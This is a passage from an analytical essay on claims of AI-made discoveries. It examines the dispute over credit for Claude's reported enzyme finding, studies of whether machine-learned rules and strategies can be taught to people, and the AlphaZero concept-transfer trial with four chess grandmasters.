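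In the second case, the two sides disagree about facts that can be checked only in private records. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), published on 23 September, announced that the company's model Claude had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which read RNA and make matching DNA.

Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, sets out Anthropic's account:

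1. The company's researchers told about 950 Claude agents to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases that nobody had characterised.
2. In about 21 hours, the agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes, selected about 3,500 candidates, and reduced them to 20.
3. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats near the gene for one enzyme. The row looked like part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for an earlier description.
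4. Laboratory experiments then showed that cells copy the repeats into a series of short RNAs.

Anthropic called the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase, and nobody yet knows what it does. The enzyme was already known, so the claim of novelty was about the repeats and an extra protein encoded beside them.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same systems for four years. His account is in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article. He found the enzymes in 2022 in unusually large phages, called jumbo phages, and the group nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons". He is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers them. He says the group knew about the repeats more than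 a year before the announcement but had not published its findings.

The group had also used Claude for about three years to write code and draft papers. Mestre had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the jumbotrons. According to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), he told the Anadolu Agency that extensions also gave Claude access to project files on Google Drive and to Slack messages. He was also struck that Anthropic's agents had used the same raw data as his group, from a 2022 experiment. The agents used it to show that an infected microbe makes a lot of the RNA in question. His group had analysed the data a year earlier and shared the result with Claude.

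Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. Outsiders can't check this denial without the training records.

There is fairly good evidence that people already had this knowledge. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures documenting Mestre's work, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the newspaper that many people in the field knew about these systems. Anthropic's statement about published work could still be entirely accurate.

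The evidence that Claude got the idea from Mestre is much weaker. Mestre told elDiarioAR, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that he had no proof. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report, quotes him as finding it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. By mid-October, according to Sabah, he was emphasising that Claude had received a narrow biological problem and a dataset that experts had already computed.

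Some evidence supports this. The Irish Times reports that the scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases and did not describe their exact prompts. In a CNN report that Scripps News carried, Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said that people at the top of their fields had guided the agents. But choosing a family of enzymes to search is very different from noticing the repeats beside one of them. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London said in the same report that the model had to judge for itself what was interesting, which he called "a real shift".

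Two groups could also have reached the same finding separately. Mestre himself said that coincidences happen and that everyone in the field is doing more or less the same things. Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. If that is true, it is slightly more plausible that public data was enough to reach the finding.

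An outside team could test whether a leak explains Claude's finding by giving the same prompts and databases to a model from a company whose products Mestre's group had never used. If that model also picked out the repeats, Claude could have found them without a leak. A failure wouldn't show that there was a leak, because the other model might be worse at biology.

Anthropic's next biological claim led to a milder argument about credit. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that researchers used Claude to search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the one that forms vaults, barrel-shaped particles of unknown function in animal cells. They found candidates in bacteria and phages, and seven formed vault-like particles in the laboratory. The biochemist Edward Marcotte said that earlier studies had already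 hinted at such proteins and that the experiments were the real advance. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had recently joined the project as an adviser, found it hard to say how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money.

### What to ask for

For a system trained by self-play, a reader should ask for the training code and for confirmation that no human games or hand-written strategies were used in training. These are usually enough to establish where the procedure came from.

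A claim about a language model needs more:

- the date on which the training text ended, and whether the training included users' conversations, preferably confirmed by an outside auditor;
- every prompt, and every document or dataset that the model could open;
- the number of runs, including the failures;
- the model's raw output beside the edited version;
- a rerun by people outside the company, with the most helpful hints removed.

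The prompts and supporting documents are the easiest of these to publish and a good place to start, since a single paper among the co-scientist's inputs changed how much credit the system could reasonably be given.

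## Testing by experiment whether people can learn it

Four grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying examples, and one amateur learned to beat KataGo with a trick found by a machine. But people usually improve at a task when they practise it, so testing whether they learned anything from the machine requires comparing them with similar people who practised without its help.

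### Michie's three criteria

Donald Michie asked for this comparison in 1988. *Ultra-strong machine learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) recounts that he judged machine learning both by how accurate its predictions are and by how well people can understand what it has learned. Later definitions mostly kept only accuracy, because it is much easier to measure.

*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes Michie's three levels, each of which adds a requirement to the one before:

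- Under the weak criterion, a system has to predict better as it gets more data.
- Under the strong criterion, it also has to put what it learned into symbols, such as written rules.
- Under the ultra-strong criterion, it also has to teach what it learned to people, who must then do better than people who studied the data by themselves.

AlphaGo meets only the weak criterion, because what it learned is a very long list of numbers. FunSearch's short program for cap sets arguably meets the strong criterion. Neither result shows that the ultra-strong criterion is met, because that depends on how people perform.

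Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turn the last criterion into a measure:

explanatory effect = (mean score on new cases after studying the machine's explanation) − (mean score on new cases after studying the examples alone)

A result above zero means the explanation helped, and one below zero means it did harm, as long as the result is too far from zero to be due to chance.

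The measure needs both a comparison group and new cases, as an invented example shows. Two groups learn to recognise poisonous mushrooms from the same 20 photographs, and one group also gets a machine's explanation. Half the mushrooms are poisonous, so guessing gives 50% accuracy on average.

| | Before studying | Same 20 photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples alone | 50% | 95% | 70% |
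| Examples and explanation | 50% | 95% | 62% |

The explanation lowered the score on new photographs by 8 points, but without the first group for comparison, it would seem to have raised the score from 50% to 62%. If the test had used only photographs people had already seen, the two groups would have seemed to do equally well, because both could remember the answers.

The trials described here can show whether a machine's procedure is teachable, but they are not evidence that it is new. The measure does not require the machine's knowledge to be new, and people mostly learned things that somebody already knew, such as how to sort a list.

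### A rule that helped and a rule that did harm

The first demonstration used inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples, so people can read its output directly. Muggleton and colleagues used it to learn a relational concept, one defined by how things are connected (as "grandparent" is defined by two parent links). Participants could not learn the concept from examples, but they applied the program's definition correctly. So a machine could most usefully teach ideas like this one, which people struggle to find themselves but can easily use once someone states them.

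Ai and colleagues then tried games, starting with noughts and crosses. They ran three trials with university students, German schoolchildren and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The explanations had no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the schoolchildren seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information.

The researchers therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. You win by holding all three territories of one island, or three territories that share a resource. The islands correspond to the rows of the noughts and crosses grid, and the resources to its columns and diagonals, but few people would notice this.

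A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules count "pairs", where a pair is two of your marks in a line whose third square is empty:

1. To win in one move, complete a line.
2. To win in two, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.
3. To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that your opponent has to block it, and check that rule 2 will then apply.

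The second rule is easy to follow in ordinary noughts and crosses. Number the squares from 1 to 9, row by row, and suppose that X has 1 and 9 and O has 3 and 5. X should play 7, which blocks O's diagonal and makes two pairs, 1 and 7 on the left side and 7 and 9 along the bottom. O can block only one of them.

For the third rule, suppose X has 1 and O has 2. X plays 7, O has to block at 4, and X plays 9, which again makes two pairs. To find this, a player has to imagine three successive positions and count the pairs in each.

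Participants answered 15 test questions, practised on nine positions with the right answers shown, and then answered 15 more. During practice, one group also got MIPlain's rules in words and pictures tailored to each position. The researchers recruited 90 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the results of 58 whose scores on the first test were close to average, 29 in each group.

For wins in one move, the explanation made no clear difference. For wins in two moves, the group with the explanation did better (p = 0.028, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if the explanation had no effect). For wins in three moves, that group's performance fell after the explanation (p = 0.005).

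The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for the benefit. Testing three kinds of position gives a researcher three chances to find a difference by luck, so a common correction requires p to be below about 0.017, and only the harm meets that threshold. A p-value also doesn't measure how large an effect is, and with 29 people in a group, any estimate of the size would be rough.

### Why an explanation can make people worse

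Ai and colleagues explain these results with a "cognitive window". An explanation helps only if people can hold the rule in mind and using it takes less effort than solving the problem directly. The first rule saves no effort because people would look for a winning move anyway. The third rule is too hard to hold in mind, and people who remember only half of it may play worse than people who never saw it.

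They measure the difficulty of learning a rule by counting the possible rules of the same length. Each rule is a list of clauses. If there are m templates for a clause, each with up to j conditions, and p terms that can fill each place, then n clauses can be written in about

m^n × p^((1 + j)n)

ways. In the Island Game, m is 4 and both p and j are 2, so each clause multiplies the number by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two clauses give 1,024 possibilities, four give about a million, and the seven clauses of the full three-move rule give about 34 billion.

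The researchers estimated the limit at about two clauses for the Mechanical Turk workers and four for a small group of students in Bamberg. But they based these estimates on what participants wrote about their strategies in the same trial, so the result for the three-move rule is not an independent test of the limits. A better test would fix the limit first and then predict which rules in another game will do harm.

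Most people also could not state the rules well when they wrote down their strategies. Even for wins in two moves, the Mechanical Turk workers described the rule well in only 2 of 37 answers with the explanation and 1 of 33 without it. Nobody described the three-move rule well.

### Teaching in steps

If a rule is too long to learn at once, a teacher can split it up. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists.

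Participants saw pictures of fruit and used a balance on the screen to compare two at a time. In the merging task, they combined two rows of fruit that were already in order of weight. In the sorting task, they put 6 to 10 fruits in order. Half of the participants learned merging first and half learned sorting first. Within each half, some also got explanations of merging based on rules that a program had learned. The researchers recruited 124 people and analysed the results of 79 who had average scores on a reasoning test, about 20 in each of the four groups.

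They scored each answer with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items and d is how far each one is from its correct place. In the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5, the 6 is three places out and the 3, 4 and 5 are one place out each. The squares add up to 12, so the score is 1 − 72/210, or about 0.66. When the correlation was negative, the researchers dropped the minus sign and halved the score, in case the person had sorted the items in reverse.

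People who learned merging first sorted better (p = 0.001). This fits the idea of teaching the simpler part first, but the timing of the test could also explain the result. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who began with sorting had a lesson on merging between their sorting practice and the test, while the others went straight from practice to test. The researchers acknowledge that such timing effects are hard to remove from a study of teaching order.

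The explanations had no significant effect on the scores for merging or sorting. With about 40 people on each side, though, the trial had a good chance of detecting only fairly large effects, of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more. (The standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary from person to person.)

The researchers also matched each person's comparisons on the balance to known sorting algorithms, with more surprising results. Among those who learned merging first without explanations, the number who used something like merge sort at least once rose from 2 of 20 in practice to 9 in the test. Among those who also got the explanations of merging, the main change was towards quicksort, from 7 of 20 to 13. So the explanations may have changed how people sorted, but they did not clearly lead people to merge sort, the algorithm whose central step they explained.

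### Explanations written by language models

In the trial with the relational concept, people saw the learned rules directly. For the game and sorting trials, experts wrote templates to turn the rules into readable explanations, and each new subject area needs new templates. Language models could produce such explanations with less expert effort. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people learn anything from explanations written by language models.

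The task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A good test divides the suspects evenly, so that either result rules out about half of them. If a fraction q of the suspects is on the smaller side, the test gives

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits of information. With eight suspects, the possible tests compare like this:

| Suspects on each side | Information (bits) |
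|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.95 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 7 | 0.54 |
| 0 and 8 | 0 |

The researchers scored each choice by how informative it was, scaled so that the best available test got 1. This score is lenient because someone who divides the suspects only roughly in half still gets close to 1.

A logic-learning program first learned the strategy as a set of rules. Two language models that specialise in code then described the rules in plain English, and a third model combined the descriptions. Other models graded the results, and the researchers read the best-rated explanations and chose ones without technical errors. This human check mattered because some highly graded explanations did not account for the structure of the circuit.

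The researchers recruited 150 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and analysed the results of 144. Of these, 40 got no explanation, 62 got the language models' explanations, and 42 got short ones written by experts. Everyone practised on circuits and was then tested on circuits, on blocked water pipes (the same problem in a different form) and on finding a number in an ordered list, where the best first step is to check the middle.

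The preregistered main analysis showed no significant difference between the groups on any of the three tasks (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). The experts' explanations didn't clearly help either.

The evidence that the experts' explanations helped comes from later analyses of smaller groups. Among the 56 people who did well on their first question, those given expert explanations scored 1.08 standard deviations higher on circuits than those given none, and 0.97 higher than those given the language models' explanations. These effects are large, but the three groups averaged fewer than 20 people each, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. The results are weak evidence that short expert explanations work, but they are a good reason to run another trial.

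The models that acted as judges graded the language models' explanations higher than the hand-written templates from the game and sorting trials, which they marked down for lacking depth and context. Yet the longer explanations gave learners no measurable advantage over studying alone, so teaching material chosen by a language model also needs to be tested on people. The explanations came from models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models might write better ones, but a high grade from another model would not show that they had.

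Explanations did not significantly raise anyone's score in the merge sort trial, although the same paper lists it among earlier successes in meeting the ultra-strong criterion. The relational concept and, with less certainty, the two-move rule provide better evidence that the criterion can be met.

### Passing a strategy from person to person

A procedure can also spread without explanation, if people watch someone use it and copy them. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a machine's strategy would survive this way after the machine was gone.

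Their 1,155 participants played a game on a network of 12 points joined by links. Each player made ten moves, and each move won or lost points: −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400. Players could see only the links leading out of the point they were on. At the start they could find links worth 200, but they had to accept at least three losses of 50 to reach the links worth 400. These are the running totals in the best case for each strategy:

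| Moves | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid losses | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Take three losses first | −50 | −100 | −150 | 250 | 650 | 1,050 | 1,450 | 1,850 | 2,250 | 2,650 |

The second strategy is behind until the seventh move. A player who takes one loss, dislikes it and goes back to the links worth 200 will never find out that the strategy eventually earns more.

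The machine players were small neural networks trained by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move as its immediate reward plus slightly less than the value of the best move after it. A move with a reward of -50 can still get a high value if it leads to large enough rewards later. The machine players had no more information about the links than people did, and they too learned to avoid losses before they learned the better strategy. But they trained on 1,000 different networks in about five minutes, while the first people practised on six.

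The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations contained only people. In the other 15, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, and all later players were human. In total, the human-only populations had 600 people and the mixed ones had 555.

From the second generation on, each person went through the same steps:

1. They practised alone on two networks.
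2. They saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which.
3. On each of four networks, they watched that player's moves, repeated them, and then tried the network themselves.
4. They played four new networks alone, and the next generation could learn from these games.

Nobody played the same network twice, except when repeating a demonstration, so remembering a route was no help in the last step.

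Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first learners chose a machine to learn from, and at least one person in each population learned the strategy. It survived in every later generation in nine of the 15 mixed populations and died out in the other six.

On average, people in generations after the first scored about 309 points more in the mixed populations than in the human-only ones (95% confidence interval 197 to 421). The difference was about 405 points for those who could learn directly from a machine, and about 229 in the last generation, where nobody had seen a machine play.

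The participants also wrote down how they played. In each generation of the mixed populations, roughly 30% to 50% described accepting losses on purpose, compared with almost nobody in the human-only populations. The next generation never saw these descriptions, so people had to work out the strategy from the moves. This is good evidence that many participants understood the strategy and weren't just copying moves, although at least half did not describe it.

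The strategy "survived" in a population if the best player in each generation scored above 2,000, which is a lenient test. Five generations is also a short time. All 15 mixed populations had the strategy in the first generation of learners, and nine still had it three generations later. If the risk of loss was constant, about 16% of the remaining populations lost the strategy each generation, and half would lose it within about four generations. Larger groups should do better, since one good player is enough to keep a strategy available to others.

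### Three conditions for a lasting change

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine can permanently change what people do only if its strategy meets three conditions. The strategy has to be hard for people to discover, or they would find it without the machine. People have to be able to learn it and pass it on. It also has to be visibly better, so that learners choose to copy it.

The pilot experiments support the first two conditions. People found simple strategies by themselves, but couldn't learn or pass on strategies that needed a long and exact series of moves. The main experiment used a strategy between these extremes.

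Support for the third comes from a computer simulation in which the machines were 1,000 times more likely than people to discover the best strategy. The machines' strategy could spread and last when the simulated learners copied the best player they could see, but not when they copied someone at random. In the real experiment, participants saw everyone's average score before choosing, which made the advantage unusually easy to recognise. The advantage of a new Go opening is harder to recognise, because a player who tries it may still lose through a mistake 100 moves later.

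The researchers cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as a case that does not yet meet the second condition. Scientists use its predictions but have not learned from it how to make such predictions themselves.

The experiment tests whether a strategy can be transmitted, but it cannot test whether the strategy is new to humanity. The researchers designed the game so that early losses would lead to a better final result, and removed the 9% of networks where a simple rule of avoiding losses did better than a simple rule of seeking them. They knew the best strategy before any machine found it and could have told the participants in one sentence, which would probably have worked at least as well as a machine's demonstration.

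The experiment also does not strictly test the ultra-strong criterion, which compares learning from examples and an explanation with learning from the same examples alone. The mixed populations had better examples to study. A strict test would have needed two groups who watched the same machine games, with only one group also getting an explanation.

### A design for a fair test

Research on people who work alongside AI has mostly neglected learning. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines 74 studies that compared people working with an AI to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only ten had conditions in which people were told the right answer after each case.

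In studies where people got the AI's explanations without the right answers, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.31 standard deviations. In studies where people got both, the combination did better by about 0.30, though the range of uncertainty includes zero. Because these were different studies, something other than feedback could explain the difference. The people in them also still had the AI's help. But the results are a reason to give learners the right answers during practice, since without them people can't tell when an explanation has misled them.

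Suppose a Go association wants to know whether club players can learn when to play a shoulder hit on the fifth line. It could run the following trial:

1. Test everyone first, then assign them at random to four groups. All four study the same positions for the same time and see the right answers. The first group gets nothing else, the second gets the machine's explanation, the third gets a strong player's explanation of the same idea, and the fourth gets an engine's suggested moves during practice but no explanation.
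2. Take away the engine and all the notes, and test everyone on new positions. In half of these, the shoulder hit should be a bad move, or a player who always chooses it will get full marks.
3. Repeat the test a month later with different positions.
4. Add a transfer test in which the same idea applies in an unfamiliar setting, such as on a smaller board. The players should also play some full games, where nobody tells them that a shoulder hit might be worth considering.
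5. Ask the players to write down when the move is good, and have people who don't know the groups grade the answers.

The association should publish which comparison will be the main one before the trial starts, and analyse everyone who took part, including the best and worst players. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each group, which is 64 for a difference of 0.5 and about 178 for 0.3. If 30% of the players don't return after a month, the association should start with about 92 per group to detect a difference of 0.5.

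The four groups make the results easier to interpret:

| Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| The second group beats the first, even after a month | The machine's explanation taught the idea |
| The second group beats the first, but only on the first day | The players forgot what they had learned |
| Only the third group beats the first | The idea is teachable, but the machine's explanation is poor |
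| The fourth group does well in practice and no better than the first in the tests | The players relied on the engine |
| No group beats the first | The explanations added nothing, or the trial was too small |

If the second group does worse than the first, the explanation did harm, and the association could try a shorter one or teach the idea in steps.

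## The AlphaZero study with four chess grandmasters

In the experiments on sorting, circuits and network games, the researchers knew the best procedure before any machine found it. In the more ambitious study of AlphaZero's chess, researchers looked for ideas that no person was known to have, without deciding beforehand what those ideas would be, and then tried to teach them to four of the world's strongest players. The study first appeared as a preprint in 2023. The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), has fuller results.

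### The human chess inside AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues had earlier looked for familiar chess ideas in AlphaZero's network, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). The network processes a position in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list of numbers. Using positions from 100,000 human games, the researchers trained a "probe" on each layer, which is a weighted sum of the layer's numbers that predicts something chess players already have a name for, such as whether a side still has both its bishops. If the probe predicts well on new positions, the layer contains that information in a form that is easy to read.

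Many of the probes worked well, although AlphaZero had never trained on a human game. They often began to work at around 32,000 of the million training steps. McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's evaluations from the numbers of pieces alone, and found that the implied value of each piece settled close to the value beginners learn. So a good deal of AlphaZero's knowledge lies in the overlap of Kim's two circles.

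But the probes typically stopped improving about halfway through the network. In the later layers, a method that works without human labels found many patterns that nobody could explain. Those layers might only be choosing moves, or they might contain ideas that were not on the researchers' list.

A probe also can't show whether the network uses the information, so *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) instead measures which concepts increase when a similar network plays the moves that a layer favours.

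### Finding a concept vector

Schut and colleagues searched the later layers for concepts, representing each one as a vector v with one weight for each number in a layer. If z is the layer's list of numbers for a position, multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the score v·z. A probe works the same way, but people have to label its training examples. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search instead of labels.

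For any position, the search gives a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it examined and rejected. If the preferred line builds something up, such as the activity of the pieces, then a suitable v should score higher along that line. The condition is

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

Here z⁺ₜ is the layer's list of numbers after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the list after t moves of a rejected one. Many vectors satisfy this, so the researchers choose the one whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values. This tends to make most weights exactly zero, which fits their view that a concept should contain nothing irrelevant.

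A vector of zeros also satisfies the condition, so a working version needs a way to rule it out. The invented example below uses a layer of three numbers and rules out the zero vector by requiring the preferred line to score at least 1 more than the rejected line.

| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred line, after one move | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Rejected line, after one move | 2 | 3 | 2 |
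| Preferred line, after two moves | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Rejected line, after two moves | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The first number is higher on the preferred line after both one move and two, so v = (0.5, 0, 0) works. It scores the preferred line 2 and the other line 1 after one move, and 2.5 and 1.5 after two. The vector (0, −0.5, −0.33) works nearly as well using the other two numbers, but the method selects the first vector because its weights have a smaller total size, 0.5 compared with 0.83.

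The full method also uses rejected lines that branch off after the first few moves. For a plan meant to prevent something, it reverses the inequality. It ignores pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

The layer that Schut and colleagues used most has 16,384 numbers, far more than the number of inequalities from one position's lines. Some vector will nearly always satisfy all of these inequalities, so many of the vectors found this way will mean nothing in any other position.

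As a first attempt to find interesting starting positions, the researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions preferred different moves. Ideas that separate these versions probably emerged late in training, and late ideas are more likely to be complex and unfamiliar to people. But two strong versions can also disagree because two moves are about equally good.

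### The teachability filter

For each candidate vector v, the researchers collected prototypes, which are other positions where v satisfies the inequalities. They then tried to teach the concept to a "student", an earlier saved copy of AlphaZero's network.

The student had to know chess but not the concept, so the researchers chose the latest earlier copy of AlphaZero that agreed with the teacher (the later network) on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained this student to match the teacher's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

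For concepts that passed this stage, the student learned much faster from the prototypes than from random positions. After going through a small set of prototypes 50 times, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 self-play training steps. The stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

Students trained on a concept's prototypes also improved more on random positions. Some of what they learned was therefore probably general chess skill rather than that particular concept.

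### The novelty filter

The second filter compares AlphaZero's games with games by human grandmasters. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from each source through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the resulting numbers, which is how many independent directions they contain. For example, the lists (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) have rank 2, not 3, because the third is the sum of the first two.

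| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (the board itself) | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19, the end of the network's main body | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23, which helps to choose the move | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered about 5% more directions than the human games. Schut and colleagues point out that the human games have a slightly higher rank at the input, so the difference isn't simply due to AlphaZero reaching more varied positions.

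The comparison gives some evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something the human games lack, but it doesn't measure what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea that never comes up in the sampled games. The network used to process both sets of games also learned from AlphaZero's own games, so it may well represent positions like those in finer detail than positions from human games. Finally, a direction that appears only in AlphaZero's games may have no use in chess.

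The filter applies the same comparison to each concept:

novelty score = (error in rebuilding v from human games) − (error in rebuilding v from AlphaZero's games)

"Rebuilding" v means combining k of the main directions from one set of games to get as close to v as possible, and the error is the squared distance that remains. For example, if v is (3, 4), the human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1), then the closest human version is (3, 0), which misses by 4, for an error of 16. AlphaZero's closest version is (0, 4), which misses by 3, for an error of 9, so the score is 16 − 9 = 7.

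Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was above zero for every k they tried. This removed a further 27.1%, so fewer than 2 in 100 original candidates passed both filters. The test may favour AlphaZero because the vectors came from positions in its games. A high score makes a concept a reasonable candidate for being new to people, but it can't replace searching chess books or asking players whether they know the idea.

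### The trial

The four participants were all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts that none of the others had, which made 13 concepts in total. There were three phases:

1. The grandmasters tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles for each concept, where a puzzle is a prototype.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. They tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

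The researchers never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to and gave no explanation beyond the moves. They randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases.

The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues gave the scores as percentages, and the published article also gives the counts:

| Grandmaster | First phase | Third phase | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
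| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |
| All four (added up here) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 11 |

The last player's third-phase result differs slightly between the two versions. The preprint gives 44%, which fits 7 of 16 puzzles. The published version gives 7 of 15 but still lists a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits a total of 16. Either way, this player solved one more puzzle than before.

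All four grandmasters improved, but nearly half of the total gain came from the player whose initial score was zero. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept (standard error 0.12), which Schut and colleagues call statistically significant.

That standard error looks too small. Each change is a whole number of puzzles, and the changes add up to 11. Even if the eight rises and two falls were as similar in size as possible, the usual formula would give a standard error of about 0.32. With that figure, the average would still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero. A cruder test, which counts only rises and falls, gives weaker evidence of improvement. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time. Both calculations treat the 13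 concepts as independent, although the results came from only four people.

### A concept that a grandmaster learned

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept in the first phase and two of the four in the third. The published article describes two of the first-phase puzzles.

In one position, White has a bishop to bring into the game. The grandmaster puts it on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves it further up the board, where a black pawn can chase it away by advancing one square, and then moves it back to the square the grandmaster chose. The only difference from going there at once is the advanced pawn, so White has in effect given Black a free pawn move.

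AlphaZero allows this because the pawn is part of the shelter around Black's king, and moving it leaves a weakness. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points for 6 by the usual count. White has no immediate checkmate and continues bringing out pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White stands better if the black pawn has advanced but has a lost position if it has not.

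In the other puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move. In one line, the move prepares White to push and sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king, which players normally avoid because it exposes the king. The sacrifice gains space and opens the position when Black is badly placed for it. The grandmaster understood the plan after seeing it but called the pawn push "not natural".

Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept in the two puzzles involves using threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of White's pieces. They say the exact connection between the puzzles isn't obvious. They also graphed how the concept relates to ones that already have names, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces.

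### Concepts that did not get through

For five of the 13 concepts, the grandmaster who studied the concept did no better afterwards. Only one grandmaster studied each concept, so this doesn't show that people can't learn those five. The results might have been different with another grandmaster or with more than four examples.

Another prototype in the article suggests why some concepts could be hard to learn, although the main text gives no scores for it. White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to White's first row and starts to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to reorganise, but Schut and colleagues report that it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

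They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it. Someone who studied a few examples could easily remember that the queen retreated without knowing when to do the same. AlphaZero's lines show what happens next, but not which features of the position make the retreat necessary.

### Other explanations for the improvement

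The grandmasters may have improved for reasons unrelated to the concepts. By the third phase, they had practised on a dozen or more difficult puzzles and knew better what the researchers wanted. A control group that studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions for the same amount of time could have tested this. Schut and colleagues made this comparison for the student network but not for the grandmasters.

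The puzzles in the third phase may also have been easier. The random split avoided any built-in bias, but each phase had only four puzzles per concept, so one or two easy ones could have raised the scores. The researchers mention this possibility and also suggest that players may have overthought a puzzle.

They also mention that the players may have been primed to look for strange moves in general. They reply that top players routinely look for non-obvious ideas and are arguably less open to priming than weaker players. That is reasonable, but the second phase also showed the players which kind of move AlphaZero tended to choose. A player who noticed that the answer was often a quiet move could have done better just by distrusting the obvious one. To detect this, the trial needed some similar-looking puzzles in which the obvious move was right.

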